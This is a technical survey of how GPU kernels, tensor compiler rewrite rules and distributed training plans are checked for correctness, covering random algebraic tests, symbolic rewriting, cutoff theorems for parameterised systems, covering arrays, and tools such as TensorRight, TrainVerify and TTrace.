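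Mirage's implementation does less than the theorem requires. It runs one test, with p = 227 and q = 113 chosen so that the calculation fits in 16-bit integers and runs quickly on a GPU. For polynomials of degree 2, the condition dk⁴ < 113 holds only if there are at most two terms. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the gap, report that they have seen no faulty program pass, and plan a stricter check for the final program of each search. Mirage's programs ran 1.1 to 2.9 times faster than the best existing ones on six benchmarks, but their correctness has only empirical support, without the theorem's guarantee.

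*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact method for a similar class of expressions, sums of the form p₁e^(h₁) + ... + p_k e^(h_k), where all p_i and h_i are polynomials and no two exponents differ only by a constant. It proves that such a sum is zero everywhere only if every p_i is zero. If a sum in one variable, x, is zero everywhere, we can divide it by its fastest-growing exponential and let x go to infinity. All the other terms vanish, so the polynomial that remains must also tend to zero, and only the zero polynomial does. The same argument then applies to the remaining terms. A checker can therefore collect terms and compare coefficients, with no random inputs. The paper's tool, Volta, used this approach to verify attention programs. It also verified a convolution that a language model had optimised over 13 rounds until it ran 1.8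 times as fast as the version in the machine learning library PyTorch.

### Rewriting with symbols

A random test can run only when every size in the program is fixed. These sizes include how many blocks a GPU program divides the work into and how many times each block repeats its loop, so Mirage has to generate and test each choice of these numbers separately. *Prism* (Wu, Padon and colleagues, 2026) leaves the numbers as symbols, so one symbolic graph represents a whole class of programs.

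Suppose a program splits the rows of a matrix X among d blocks, applies the exponential function to every entry in each block, and joins the results. Prism represents this as comb(exp(part(X))). One rule is that exp(part(X)) = part(exp(X)), because a function that acts on each entry separately can be applied before or after splitting with the same result. Another is that comb(part(Y)) = Y, because joining undoes splitting. Applying both rules turns the expression into exp(X). Neither step depends on d, so the program is correct for every d that divides the rows evenly.

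Prism has about 70 such rules and applies them with an e-graph, a data structure that holds many equivalent expressions at once. This method has no random error, but a single wrong rule could lead Prism to certify a faulty program. The rules have no formal soundness proof, though Wu and colleagues checked them by hand and ran random tests on every program Prism generated, and every program passed. The rules are also incomplete. For instance, they cannot show that T + T equals 2T. Prism's programs were up to 2.2 times faster than those of earlier search systems. Its symbols cover how the work is divided, but proofs for tensors of every rank and shape need further arguments.

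### Where the algebra stops

Schwartz–Zippel works because a nonzero polynomial of low degree cannot be zero almost everywhere, but a nonzero function computed by a ReLU network can be, as the triangular bump shows. Arithmetic modulo p does not solve this problem, because it has no useful notion of positive and negative. Modulo 7, −1 and 6 are the same number, so it is unclear whether ReLU should replace that number with zero. Mirage's random test excludes ReLU. Its developers built a separate verifier for programs that use ReLU, which requires the user to supply properties of each operation.

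Branches that depend on the data cause the same difficulty. A program that sorts numbers or selects the k largest does different arithmetic for different inputs, so no single formula describes it. Volta rejects these programs, including the step in some language models that selects which parts of the network process a word.

Real programs use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds the result of each operation, so the identities hold only approximately. In 32-bit arithmetic, (2^24 + 1) + 1 gives 2^24, because the computer rounds away each 1 as it adds it, while 2^24 + (1 + 1) gives 2^24 + 2. An algebraic test can certify that A(B + C) = AB + AC, but programs that compute the two sides may still print different digits. Volta treats all values as exact real numbers because a checker that required identical rounding would reject nearly every optimised program.

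### Programs written by language models

Language models now write many GPU programs, known as kernels. A kernel is usually tested by running it and a trusted reference on a few random inputs and accepting it if the outputs are close. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Sarkar, 2026) reports that KernelBench, a common benchmark, uses five random inputs at one fixed shape. If a kernel computes a polynomial, one random input would almost always expose a wrong formula at that shape, provided the comparison was exact. Extra random inputs therefore do little about the two main weaknesses, the tolerance for small differences and the fixed shape.

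In Sarkar's softmax example, whether a test exposes the bug depends on the input's shape. GPU kernels process data in blocks of fixed size and fill the unused places in the last block. A softmax kernel should fill them with −∞, so that each adds e^(−∞) = 0 to the sum, but the faulty kernel fills them with 0, so each adds e^0 = 1. With blocks of four and the input (0, 0, 0), it returns 1/4 for each entry instead of 1/3. When the input fills the block exactly, the kernel is correct whatever the values are. It failed 13 of 30 tests with randomly chosen shapes, but none of 10 tests that used only regular sizes such as 256.

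Sarkar tested nine faulty kernels and fifteen correct ones. All nine faulty kernels passed a benchmark-style check, but tests with varied shapes and tighter tolerances caught them all without rejecting any correct kernel. He planted the faults himself, basing them on documented mistakes by language models, so the experiment shows which faults can pass the benchmark-style check but not how common they are.

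Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, tested 2,638 model-generated kernels from a public collection. All had a recorded speed-up, which they treated as a sign that the original system had accepted them. Of these kernels, 62.1% failed at least one of their checks, and 39.5% failed one that involves no tolerance, such as giving identical results on repeated runs. Most of the 39.5% comes from a single check that uses inputs containing infinities or NaN ("not a number", the result of calculations such as 0/0). A kernel fails this check if it returns an ordinary number where the reference does not. Without that check, the figure is 8.7%. Shah and Shrestha argue that a replacement should behave exactly like the original, but a developer whose data never contain such values would have reason to prefer the lower figure.

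Kernels in production software have similar faults. *RACER* (Vu and Tan, 2026) examined 2,408 kernels and found 82 bugs, 76 of them previously unknown. RACER runs a kernel on symbols instead of numbers, so each output becomes a formula that it can compare with the reference. In one case, a kernel combined the wrong pair of inputs, and its formula differed from the reference by s(x₁ − x₂). Setting s = 1, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 exposes the error. Comparing the kernel with an independent reference on random inputs would also have caught it.

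Other bugs would survive much more testing. Vu and Tan estimate that even testing every possible input tensor against a correct reference would find only 47 of the 82. One kernel needs to recover a variance from the stored value 1/√(variance + ε), where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. It adds ε where it should subtract it, so the result is too large by 2ε, which is small enough to pass as rounding error. Another computes its 64 outputs correctly but then writes 4,032 more values into the memory after them, which the test does not check. A third adds its result to a memory cell without first setting the cell to zero, so its output is correct whenever the cell already contains zero.

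For 1,698 of the kernels, RACER proved at least one equivalence and found no sign of a bug. It could not run another 499, some because their branches or memory addresses depend on the data. Each proof covers all input values but only one set of tensor sizes, so it would not rule out a fault that appears only at other sizes, like the one in Sarkar's softmax kernel.

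## When checking small systems settles all larger ones

A proof that two kernels are equivalent at one set of tensor sizes doesn't show that they are equivalent at any other. Designers of network protocols have a similar problem, because they write a program for one computer without knowing how many computers will run it together. Each number of computers, n, gives a separate system built from n copies of the same component. Parameterised verification is the problem of proving a property for every n. Each component usually has finitely many states, so a program called a model checker can explore all the states of any one system. But if each component has ten states, the system can have 10^n states, and infinitely many sizes will always remain unchecked.

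*Parameterized Model Checking of Token-Passing Systems* (Aminof, Jacobs and colleagues, 2013) defines a cutoff for a class of components and properties as a number c such that checking all sizes up to c is enough for every component and property in the class. The class matters because a single component and a single property always have a cutoff. If the property fails at some size, the smallest such size is a cutoff, and if it never fails, 1 is. But a tester can't use that cutoff without knowing its value. Cutoffs are useful when a theorem supplies them in advance, whether for the number of components, as here, or for tensor rank or string length.

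### Why no general cutoff exists

Apt and Kozen (1986) proved in *Limits for automatic verification of finite-state concurrent systems* that parameterised verification is undecidable in general, even though each system is finite. *Decidability in Parameterized Verification*, by Bloem, Jacobs and colleagues, describes the proof now typical in the field, which uses two-counter machines. These are programs whose only memory, apart from their position in the program, is two whole-number counters. They can add 1 to a counter, subtract 1 from it, and test whether it is zero. These machines can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can decide whether a given one halts.

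A system of n + 1 finite components can imitate such a machine for n steps. One component, the controller, follows the machine's program, and the other n provide storage. Each storage component can carry a mark for the first counter and a mark for the second, and a counter's value is the number of components that carry its mark. To add 1, the controller makes one more component set the mark. If every storage component already has the mark, the controller stops. To test for zero, it checks whether any component has the mark. A counter grows by at most 1 per step, so n storage components are enough for n steps.

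The property to verify is that the controller never reaches the machine's halting instruction. This holds for every n exactly when the machine never halts, so an algorithm for parameterised verification would solve the halting problem.

If the machine counts to 1,000 and then halts, every system with fewer than 1,000 storage components passes and every larger one fails. Some short programs count much further before they halt. No formula can compute a sufficient cutoff from the text of the components, because testing up to that size would then solve the halting problem, which no algorithm can do.

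### Token rings

Cutoffs reappear when the components have less power to communicate. In a token ring, n identical processes form a circle and pass a single token clockwise. The token carries no information, but holding it might give a process permission to write to a shared file. According to Aminof and colleagues, Emerson and Namjoshi showed in 1995 that a cutoff of 4 is enough for a large class of properties about pairs of processes. One such property is mutual exclusion, which requires that no two processes ever write at the same time. If it holds in rings of two, three and four processes, it holds in every larger ring, whatever program the processes run.

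To see why, suppose the program has a fault that lets a process pass on the token before it has finished writing. In some run of a ring of 1,000, processes 17 and 640 write at the same time. There are 622 processes between them on one side and 376 on the other. Each group affects 17 and 640 only by delaying the token, so one process can replace the group by holding the token for a while before passing it on. Processes 17 and 640 can then take the same steps in the same order, so they also write at the same time in a ring of four. If they are neighbours, one group is empty and a ring of three is enough. Both groups are empty only in a ring of two, so these cases cover every arrangement of two processes on a ring.

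Lipparini proves the general version in a master's thesis. The smaller ring must keep the chosen processes in the same order, and wherever other processes separated two of them, at least one must remain. The two rings are then stuttering equivalent, meaning the chosen processes go through the same visible changes in both, though the pauses between changes may differ in length. The correspondence works in both directions, so a failure found in the small ring also occurs in the large one.

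The argument needs several assumptions:

- **No counting of steps.** Suppose every process passes the token on at once. The property "the token returns within 50 steps" is true in a ring of four and false in a ring of 51. The theorem therefore excludes properties that refer to the next step, since these can be combined to count.
- **No stopping.** Every process must go on receiving and sending the token forever. Otherwise, the process that replaces a group might never pass the token on.
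- **No message in the token.** If the token carries even one bit, the problem is undecidable. The processes between 17 and 640 can then read and change the bit, and a long row of them can carry out a computation that a single process cannot.
- **No choice of direction.** In a two-way ring where processes can choose both where to send the token and where to receive it from, Aminof and colleagues show that even properties of a single process become undecidable.

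For a property about every choice of k processes, the cutoff for a ring is 2k, because each of the k gaps between them needs at most one extra process. If every process can pass the token to every other, the cutoff is k + 1, because one extra process can replace all the rest.

Aminof and colleagues also found cutoffs that no algorithm can compute. For any infinite collection of network layouts, a cutoff exists for properties of k processes that describe single runs without counting steps. A layout affects the k chosen processes only through the routes the token can take among them, and there are only finitely many possibilities. Choosing one layout for each set of possibilities that occurs in the collection gives a finite list that settles the property for all layouts, and the size of the largest layout on the list is a cutoff. For some collections, however, no algorithm can find such a list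 for every k. The length complexity of context-free grammars is also uncomputable.

### How long a run is long enough

Even a system of fixed size can run forever, so a claim about its behaviour must hold for runs of every length. Bounded model checking searches for a violation among all runs of up to k steps. Finding none doesn't rule out a violation in a longer run unless k has reached the completeness threshold, the depth beyond which searching further cannot reveal a new violation.

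Consider a twelve-hour clock whose hand starts at 0 and moves forward by either 4 or 6 hours at each step. The positions it can reach are:

| Steps | Positions reached for the first time |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4, 6 |
| 2 | 8, 10 |
| 3 | 2 |
| 4 | none |

A two-step search finds no violation of "the hand never points to 2", but the run 0, 4, 8, 2 violates it at the third step. The threshold for claims that the hand never reaches some position is 3, because from 2 the hand can move only to 6 or 8, and the search has already covered every move from those. Eight runs of three steps therefore prove that the hand never points to 7, however long the clock runs.

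For such "never" properties, the threshold is the fewest steps that can reach the most distant reachable state. A system with N states has a threshold of at most N − 1, because a shortest route never visits the same state twice. Real programs have so many states that this bound is often useless, and finding the true threshold may be as hard as verifying the property by other means.

With real numbers, there may be no threshold. If x starts at 1 and halves at each step, the claim "x never falls below 0.001" first fails after ten steps. Replacing 0.001 with a smaller number postpones the failure, and x never repeats a value. Neural networks that act repeatedly on their surroundings often have real-valued states. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) shows that verifying properties without a time limit is undecidable in general for groups of such networks with memory. Its methods,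 based on bounded model checking, can still settle some of these properties from finite runs, but each is sound or complete, not both.

### Groups of agents of any size

The designers of a robot swarm may also not know n. In *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013) identified a class of conventionally programmed agents for which checking one system, with as many agents as the cutoff, is enough to verify systems with any number of agents. They applied the method to a robotic example.

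Later work has relied on agents that can detect that something is happening but cannot count how often. Bloem and colleagues give an example from guarded protocols, in which a process may take certain steps only if at least one other process is in a particular state. With q states per process, the cutoff is q + 2, because a second process in the same state does not affect whether the step is possible. *Parameterized Verification of Systems with Precise (0,1)-Counter Abstraction* (2025) extends this idea to several other kinds of system. Its framework decides many of their properties in a single finite model.

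*Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) applies the same idea to agents that use neural networks. Its theorems require all agents to run the same network and program, start in the same state and act simultaneously. An agent's next state may depend on its own state and action, the environment, and the set of actions the group has just performed, but not on which agents performed an action or how many did. The properties must also have a fixed time limit.

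Under these assumptions, a larger group can always imitate a smaller one, because each extra agent can copy an existing agent without changing the set of actions. Kouvaros and colleagues represent the rest of an arbitrarily large group with a "zero-one" agent, which records whether each possible state is occupied. For a property of m agents that must hold in every run, it is enough to check m ordinary agents alone and m ordinary agents with the zero-one agent. For a property that must hold in at least one run, it is enough to check ordinary groups up to the first size that can imitate the combined system for the required number of steps.

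Kouvaros and colleagues use the example of a game in which a colony needs a guard. Each agent starts with 3 health points and can have at most 4. An agent loses 2 points by guarding and gains 1 by resting if another agent guards. If nobody guards, every agent loses 3. An agent with no points left is dead. A small network with two hidden layers of four ReLU units takes an agent's health as input and outputs whether the agent is willing to guard. The researchers trained the network in games with four agents, then asked whether any two agents in a colony can both still be alive after k steps.

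For k = 2, a colony of two agents succeeds, which settles the question for every larger colony. For k = 3, 4 and 5, a colony of two fails and a colony of three succeeds. Three is also the smallest size that can imitate the combined system, so the property holds for every colony of three or more.

Two agents cannot last. If they take turns guarding, their health goes from (3, 3) to (1, 4) and then to (2, 2). At the next step, an agent that guards would die, and if neither guards, both die. Three agents who take turns can continue because each loses 2 points and gains 2 in every round of three steps.

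For k = 5, the checks on two and three agents took 61 and 133 seconds. Checking six agents directly exceeded the one-hour limit even for k = 4. The stronger requirement that two agents survive in every possible run fails after one step, because all agents may rest even when some are willing to guard.

The result holds for colonies of any size, but only for one trained network and at most five steps. If the game's rules required the colony to have two guards at once, the set of actions would no longer determine what happens next, and the theorems would not apply. They also would not apply to agents that decide by majority vote.

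### Assumptions based on past bugs

Many testers rely on small cases without having a theorem of this kind. They assume that most faults have a counterexample within some small scope, such as three users, three files and three folders. Daniel Jackson, who developed the modelling language Alloy, called this assumption the small-scope hypothesis. Alloy's analyser therefore searches every case up to a scope that the user chooses, which can find faults that a few hand-picked large examples would miss.

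The word "most" distinguishes the hypothesis from a cutoff, which allows no exceptions. A program that stores items in an array with 256 places can handle every list of up to ten items correctly and still fail on the 257th item. Unlike the ring of 1,000, this counterexample cannot be reduced to a smaller one, because the fault appears only when there are more than 256 items.

Combinatorial interaction testing makes a similar assumption about configuration options. Suppose a program has three options, each on or off. There are eight configurations, but four are enough to test every pair of settings:

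| Test | Compression | Encryption | Caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | off | off | off |
| 2 | off | on | on |
| 3 | on | off | on |
| 4 | on | on | off |

For any two columns, the four rows contain all four combinations of on and off. A list with this property is a 2-way covering array, and a t-way covering array contains every combination of settings for any t options. Test 2 exposes a fault that appears whenever encryption and caching are both on, but all four tests pass if the fault appears only when all three options are on.

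The reduction in tests grows quickly with the number of options. Ten on/off options have 1,024 configurations, but six tests cover all pairs. In the first test, every option is off. Each option is on in a different set of three of the other five tests, and there are exactly ten such sets. Any two sets overlap, so some test has both options on. Since the sets differ, each also includes a test that the other lacks, which provides the two mixed combinations.

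The case for testing only small combinations comes from records of failures. In 2004, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo published the best-known figures, which cover medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. One or two conditions triggered 70% to 97% of the failures, depending on the system, and no failure needed more than six.

If a tester knew that every possible fault in a program involved at most six options and always appeared when those options had the wrong settings, passing a 6-way covering array would prove that the program had no faults. Records of past failures do not establish this for a new program, because they contain only failures that somebody noticed, and a fault that requires eight unusual settings at once may go unnoticed for years. The records are good evidence that testing pairs and triples of options is a sensible use of a limited number of tests, and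 they might support an estimate of how many faults remain in similar software.

It is also unclear how far records from conventional software apply to neural networks. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) measured how changes to an input combine in four image classification tasks and one text classification task. One experiment applied three changes to each input, such as brightness, zoom and motion blur, each at a severity from 0 (no change) to 5, which gives 216 combinations. All three changes are active in 125 of these, and at most two are active in the other 91. The score for a combination is the fraction of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly.

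If the changes acted independently, the scores could be multiplied. A network that keeps 90%, 80% and 70% of its answers right under three separate changes would score about 50% under all three. But the changes often don't act independently, so Arif and colleagues trained a second model, a random forest, on results from the 91 simpler combinations and used it to predict the other 125. They then measured all 216 to check the predictions. More than 90% of the predictions were within 10 percentage points of the measured scores, although this figure includes the 91 combinations used for training. For the 27 combinations in which all three changes had severity 3 or more, none of which were used for training, the error in the average score was at most 10.9 points on any task.

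Measuring only the simpler combinations reduced the number of times the network had to run by 58%, and stopping each measurement once its score had settled increased the reduction to as much as 83%. Arif and colleagues warn that the predictions can be wrong when three changes interact in a way that no pair reveals, and recommend measuring some three-way combinations if a tester suspects this. The predictions were less accurate for handwritten digits and traffic signs than for the other tasks. An error of 10 points may be acceptable for finding the conditions under which a network performs worst, but it is too large to certify that a network meets a required score of 95%. Because each score is an average over many inputs, even a perfect prediction would not identify which traffic sign the network will misread.

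## Checking tensor programs for every rank and shape

A compiler for neural networks applies its rewrite rules to whatever model a user supplies. Each rule should therefore be correct for tensors of every rank (number of axes) and shape (the sizes of those axes), including those its author never tried. *TensorRight* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule that is correct for every list but wrong for tables. The rule replaces program A with program B, both of which take a tensor Y as input. Program A keeps the first half of Y along each axis, rounding up, then zeroes every entry whose indices are all at least 1, counting from 0. Program B keeps every second entry along each axis, starting with entry 0, then zeroes entries in the same way.

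Given the list (1, 2, 3), program A keeps (1, 2) and program B keeps (1, 3). Both then write zeros from index 1 onwards and return (1, 0). They also agree on a list of any length, because both keep entry 0 and replace everything after it with zeros.

Let Y be the table with rows (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9). Program A keeps the rows (1, 2) and (4, 5), while program B keeps (1, 3) and (7, 9). Each program then sets only its bottom-right entry to zero, because only that entry has both indices at least 1. Program A returns (1, 2) and (4, 0), and program B returns (1, 3) and (7, 0). These outputs differ, so the rule is false, but a tester who tried only lists would have accepted it even after trying every length.

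XLA, a compiler for the machine learning frameworks TensorFlow, PyTorch and JAX, has 175 rules in the part that simplifies programs. Its developers rely on unit tests and restrict the rules to cases they feel sure about. Earlier automatic checkers did not cover all ranks and sizes either. PET's random tests need fixed sizes. TASO, a 2019 system that searches for faster tensor programs, derives its rewrites from a list of axioms. It applies these rewrites to tensors of any size, but checks the axioms only on small tensors of fixed size.

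### Finding a sufficient rank

TensorRight proves rules for all ranks and sizes at once. The user writes each rule in terms of groups of axes, and all the axes in a group play the same role. In a general matrix multiplication, for example, the program sums over some axes, matches others between the two inputs, and leaves the rest alone. Each group can stand for any number of axes, but some groups must have the same number as each other. If a program adds a tensor to its own transpose, for instance, the tensor must have as many row axes as column axes. TensorRight puts such groups in one class.

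For each class, TensorRight computes a cutoff k. If a rule holds for ranks up to k, it also holds for every higher rank. To find k, TensorRight counts the conditions in the rule and the pairs of different reads of the same input tensor. A condition is a requirement on every axis, such as "every index is at least 1". A tensor with n different reads contributes n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The cutoff is the sum of the two counts, or 1 if that sum is zero.

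The rule above has one condition, which decides whether an entry becomes zero. To compute the output at position a, program A reads Y at a and program B reads Y at 2a, which makes one pair. The sufficient rank is therefore 2.

To see why this works, suppose a rule fails on some tensor whose rank is greater than k. We want to delete an axis and still have a counterexample. Two things could go wrong:

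- A false condition could become true. This happens only if it fails along exactly one axis and we delete that axis. A true condition stays true whichever axis we delete.
- Two reads of different entries could become reads of the same entry, which cannot hold two different values. This happens only if the two positions differ along exactly one axis and we delete that axis.

Each condition and each pair of reads therefore protects at most one axis. If there are more than k axes, at least one is unprotected. We delete it and give the smaller tensor the same values at the positions the programs read. Both programs do the same arithmetic as before, so their outputs still differ. Any precondition of the rule remains true because it too is a requirement on every axis. Repeating this until k axes remain produces a counterexample of rank k.

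For three axes, programs A and B can disagree at position (0, 0, 1), where A reads Y at (0, 0, 1) and B reads it at (0, 0, 2). These positions differ only along the last axis, so we must keep that axis. The condition "every index is at least 1" fails along both of the other axes, and one failure is enough to make it false, so we can delete either one. This leaves position (0, 1), where the programs returned 2 and 3 for the table above. Deleting another axis would remove the disagreement. Without the first axis, the condition would be true and both programs would return zero, and without the second, both would read entry 0.

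The computed rank can be higher than necessary. For example, adding l₁ zeros at the start of each axis and then l₂ more is the same as adding l₁ + l₂ at once. This rule has two conditions and one read, so TensorRight checks ranks 1 and 2. Arora and colleagues point out that one condition implies the other, so rank 1 would have been enough.

### Sizes without a limit

There are now finitely many ranks to check, but each still includes infinitely many shapes. TensorRight handles the shapes with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be satisfied. TensorRight represents a tensor as an unknown function from positions to values, and its sizes and indices as unknown whole numbers with no upper limit.

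For the padding rule on lists, the two sides give the following outputs at index a:

- Left: Y(a − l₂ − l₁) if a ≥ l₂ and a − l₂ ≥ l₁, and otherwise 0.
- Right: Y(a − l₁ − l₂) if a ≥ l₁ + l₂, and otherwise 0.

The solver searches for values of a, l₁ and l₂ and a function Y that make the outputs differ. If l₁ and l₂ cannot be negative, no such combination exists, so one query proves the rule for lists of every length. Without that precondition, the rule is false, because padding by a negative amount removes entries. For example, if l₁ = −1 and l₂ = 1, the left side turns (5, 6) into (6) and then (0, 6), while the right side leaves (5, 6) unchanged.

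Sums are harder because the number of terms is unknown. TensorRight tries to show that both sides add up the same values, without expanding the sums. The user must supply a way of pairing the terms, and the solver checks that every term is paired with exactly one other and that paired terms are always equal. This was enough for 13 of 17 rules with sums or similar reductions. For the other four, the user has to finish the argument.

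The results for XLA's 175 rules were:

| System | Rules expressed | Rules proved | What the check covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TensorRight | 121 | 115 | Every rank and size |
| PET | 18 | 16 | Fixed rank and sizes |
| TASO | 14 | 6 | Fixed rank and sizes |

Of the rules, 61 have preconditions, which PET and TASO cannot express. TensorRight proved 108 rules in less than a second each, and the slowest took 23 seconds. One axis per group was enough for 110 of the 115 rules, so tests on the simplest tensors would have covered every rank for those rules. But without the computed bound, a tester could not have distinguished those rules from the rule for programs A and B.

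TensorRight cannot express any of the 29 rules that depend on how a tensor's entries are laid out, such as those with reshape or bitcast operations. Reshaping a table with three columns into a list moves entry (i, j) to position 3i + j. This position depends on both indices and on the number of columns, so the argument can no longer treat each axis separately. Three other rules timed out, and three could not be proved because the necessary rules for sums were missing. The proofs also concern versions of the rules that the researchers wrote in TensorRight's language, so XLA's code could still implement a proved rule incorrectly.

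A proof can also let developers generalize a rule. One XLA rule merges padding into the convolution that follows it, but only if the padding adds nothing between entries and the convolution does not spread its input apart. XLA's developers wrote in a code comment that they "cowardly refuse to think about" the general case. Arora and colleagues worked out the general formula and proved it with TensorRight. For example, if the convolution spreads its input so that neighbouring entries are three positions apart, two zeros added beforehand become six positions of padding in the merged convolution.

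### Checking a training plan on smaller tensors

Developers of large language models divide training among thousands of GPUs. The tensors in a plan for dividing it have known ranks and sizes, but they are too large for a solver to handle entry by entry. Checking the plan therefore depends on whether a proof for small tensors also covers the full-sized ones.

Suppose a layer computes x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ on two GPUs that each hold one weight. One GPU computes x₁w₁ and the other computes x₂w₂. They then exchange and add their results in an operation called all-reduce, so both have the full sum. If a programmer leaves out the all-reduce, each GPU continues with only its own term. The program does not crash, and training may appear normal for weeks.

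Lu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *TrainVerify*, found between 25 and 28 bugs in parallelisation in each of three training systems. Ordinary tests have trouble exposing them, since rounding causes small differences even in correct programs and no single GPU can run the full model for comparison. TrainVerify therefore compares the plan with the model's single-device definition symbolically:

1. It extracts a graph of operations from each version, covering a whole training step, including the calculation of gradients and the updates to the weights.
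2. It replaces the numbers in the tensors with symbols that can stand for any real numbers.
3. It uses records of how the plan divides each tensor to cut both graphs into matching stages.
4. It finds the smallest tensor sizes for each stage that preserve the structure of the calculation.
5. An SMT solver tries to prove, for each stage, that if the inputs of the two versions match, their outputs match too.

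The original inputs match by assumption. If the first stage passes, its outputs also match. Later stages take these outputs as inputs, so the same argument continues to the end of the graph. The solver can check many stages at the same time because each check assumes only matches that earlier stages must establish. The whole plan passes only if every stage passes.

Shape reduction, the fourth step, shrinks the tensors. Every entry of a matrix product comes from the same calculation on a different row and column, so most entries add nothing new to the check. The sizes still have lower limits. If a plan divides an axis among eight GPUs, that axis must keep at least eight entries, one for each GPU. The axis along which a matrix multiplication adds products must keep at least two entries, because with only one, the solver could not detect a missing addition.

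Lists with two entries are enough to check whether two operations are equal if each combines a whole list using one binary operation for which order and grouping do not matter. If the operations agree on all pairs, they use the same binary operation and therefore agree on longer lists. Lists with one entry are not enough, because a sum and a maximum agree on all of them but differ on (1, 2), where they give 3 and 2.

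TrainVerify took 8.0 hours to verify a plan for training the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 8,192 GPUs, and 9.0 hours to verify one for training the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 GPUs. It ran on a single 32-core machine with 1.34 terabytes of memory. Verification time depends on how a plan divides the tensors but hardly at all on their original sizes. The plans came from a system called nnScaler, and the one for DeepSeek-V3 only approximates the setup that DeepSeek used.

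Lu and colleagues tested TrainVerify on real faults by reproducing 14 known bugs in plans for a smaller Llama model. TrainVerify caught each one within a minute. It also found a new problem in nnScaler's example code. Some plans split a text among GPUs but restarted the position numbers in each piece, as if it were a separate text.

### Does agreement at a few positions extend to all?

The guarantee for full-sized tensors depends on a theorem about index maps. Each output entry is a fixed formula applied to certain input entries, and an index map gives the positions of those entries. The theorem assumes these maps are linear. For a list, this means each position is a constant times the output index plus another constant. Lu and colleagues stated in an earlier preprint that if two programs agree at one output index for all inputs, they agree at every index.

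A list of three entries shows why linearity is not enough. The identity returns (x₀, x₁, x₂), and reversal returns (x₂, x₁, x₀). Their index maps are i and 2 − i, both linear. The two programs agree at the middle index for every input, but they differ at the other two whenever x₀ and x₂ differ. Both programs also satisfy the requirement in the preprint's full proof that every entry a formula reads must affect its result. The theorem was about operations in language models, and reversal is not on TrainVerify's list of supported operations, but nothing in the proof rules it out. Two different linear maps can agree at one index, but the proof assumes that linearity makes a match at one index carry over to the rest.

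The final version of the paper requires agreement at every index whose coordinates are all 0 or 1. For a list, these are indices 0 and 1, and reversal fails at 0. For a table, they are the four positions in the top-left corner. TrainVerify's check meets this condition by keeping at least two entries along every output axis that matters to the calculation and comparing all the outputs.

If each output comes from a single input entry, this is enough for lists, because two points determine a line. It is not enough in general when an output combines several entries. Compare the programs x[2i] + x[1] and x[i] + x[i + 1]:

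| Output index i | x[2i] + x[1] | x[i] + x[i + 1] |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | x₀ + x₁ | x₀ + x₁ |
| 1 | x₂ + x₁ | x₁ + x₂ |
| 2 | x₄ + x₁ | x₂ + x₃ |

All the index maps are linear, and the programs agree at indices 0 and 1 for every input but differ at index 2. At index 0, x[2i] matches x[i], while at index 1 it matches x[i + 1]. The proof requires the same matching to work at all the tested indices. The final paper's proof sketch includes the claim that it does, but agreement at those indices does not imply this.

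The gap closes if a step along an output axis shifts every position the program reads in a tensor by the same amount. PET's proof uses this property, and matrix multiplication and convolution both have it. The program x[2i] + x[1] does not, because one position moves by two and the other stays fixed. Softmax also lacks it, because the entry in the numerator changes with the output index while the entries in the denominator stay the same. Operations without this property need a separate argument.

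Another solution is to test more indices. If both programs add k entries of a list, agreement at k + 1 indices is enough. We can give each program a polynomial in t whose roots are the positions it reads. In the example, these are (t − 2i)(t − 1) and (t − i)(t − i − 1). The programs read the same positions at index i exactly when the polynomials are equal. Their difference is i(1 − i), which is zero only at i = 0 and i = 1. For sums of k entries, each coefficient has degree at most k in i, so polynomials that are equal at k + 1 indices are equal at all of them.

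In this artificial example, keeping two entries per axis is not enough to guarantee correctness at full size. For each kind of stage, someone therefore needs to show that the index maps meet the condition or keep more entries. The example does not show that TrainVerify has ever accepted a faulty plan.

### Kernels, communication and rounding

TensorRight and TrainVerify take the definition of each operation as given and do not examine the kernels. TrainVerify also leaves out the libraries that send data between GPUs. A verified plan could therefore still use Sarkar's faulty softmax kernel. Kernel tests do not always fill this gap. Shah and Shrestha also wrote kernels for training a type of recurrent network, and ran them on the GPU with only two sizes for one axis and one size for each of two others. At the larger of the two sizes, the error in the assembled calculation exceeded their limit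 by 4%.

Both systems also use exact arithmetic and do not account for rounding. *TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by running the programs instead of proving them equivalent. It runs a trusted single-GPU version twice, changing the input by about the size of a rounding error the second time, and records how much the intermediate tensors change. It then runs one step of the distributed program and reports any tensor that deviates by much more than that.

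TTrace exposed 11 known bugs and 3 new ones in the training system Megatron-LM. In one faulty run, the loss, which measures the model's error, took 4,000 steps and more than six hours to differ by 3% from that of a correct run. Jiang and colleagues considered using an SMT solver but judged that custom kernels would be infeasible to trace and that the resulting formulas would take too much computation to solve. TrainVerify avoids these obstacles by ignoring the insides of kernels and solving small stages separately. TTrace runs the actual kernels, but a passing result applies only to the inputs and configuration tested, typically with a smaller version of the model.

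The training system *HyperParallel-FSDP* (2026) includes a similar test, which compares the gradients from two ways of running the same training step. Its documentation describes this as an engineering check, not a complete proof of equivalence. The paper also reports a 1,000-step run whose losses had a correlation above 0.999997 with a baseline's. Correlation alone is weak evidence of equality, because it would be exactly 1 even if one run's losses were always double the other's.

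The same model can also have several independent implementations. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (Zhan, Xia and Hu, 2026) compares implementations from Transformers, a library of reference implementations, with those from vLLM, which is designed for speed. Its tool, Emerge, runs both and looks for intermediate tensors with nearly equal values. For each match, it proposes a general rewrite rule that would explain it and tries to validate the rule. Emerge then uses the validated rules to combine larger and larger parts of the two programs until it reaches the outputs.

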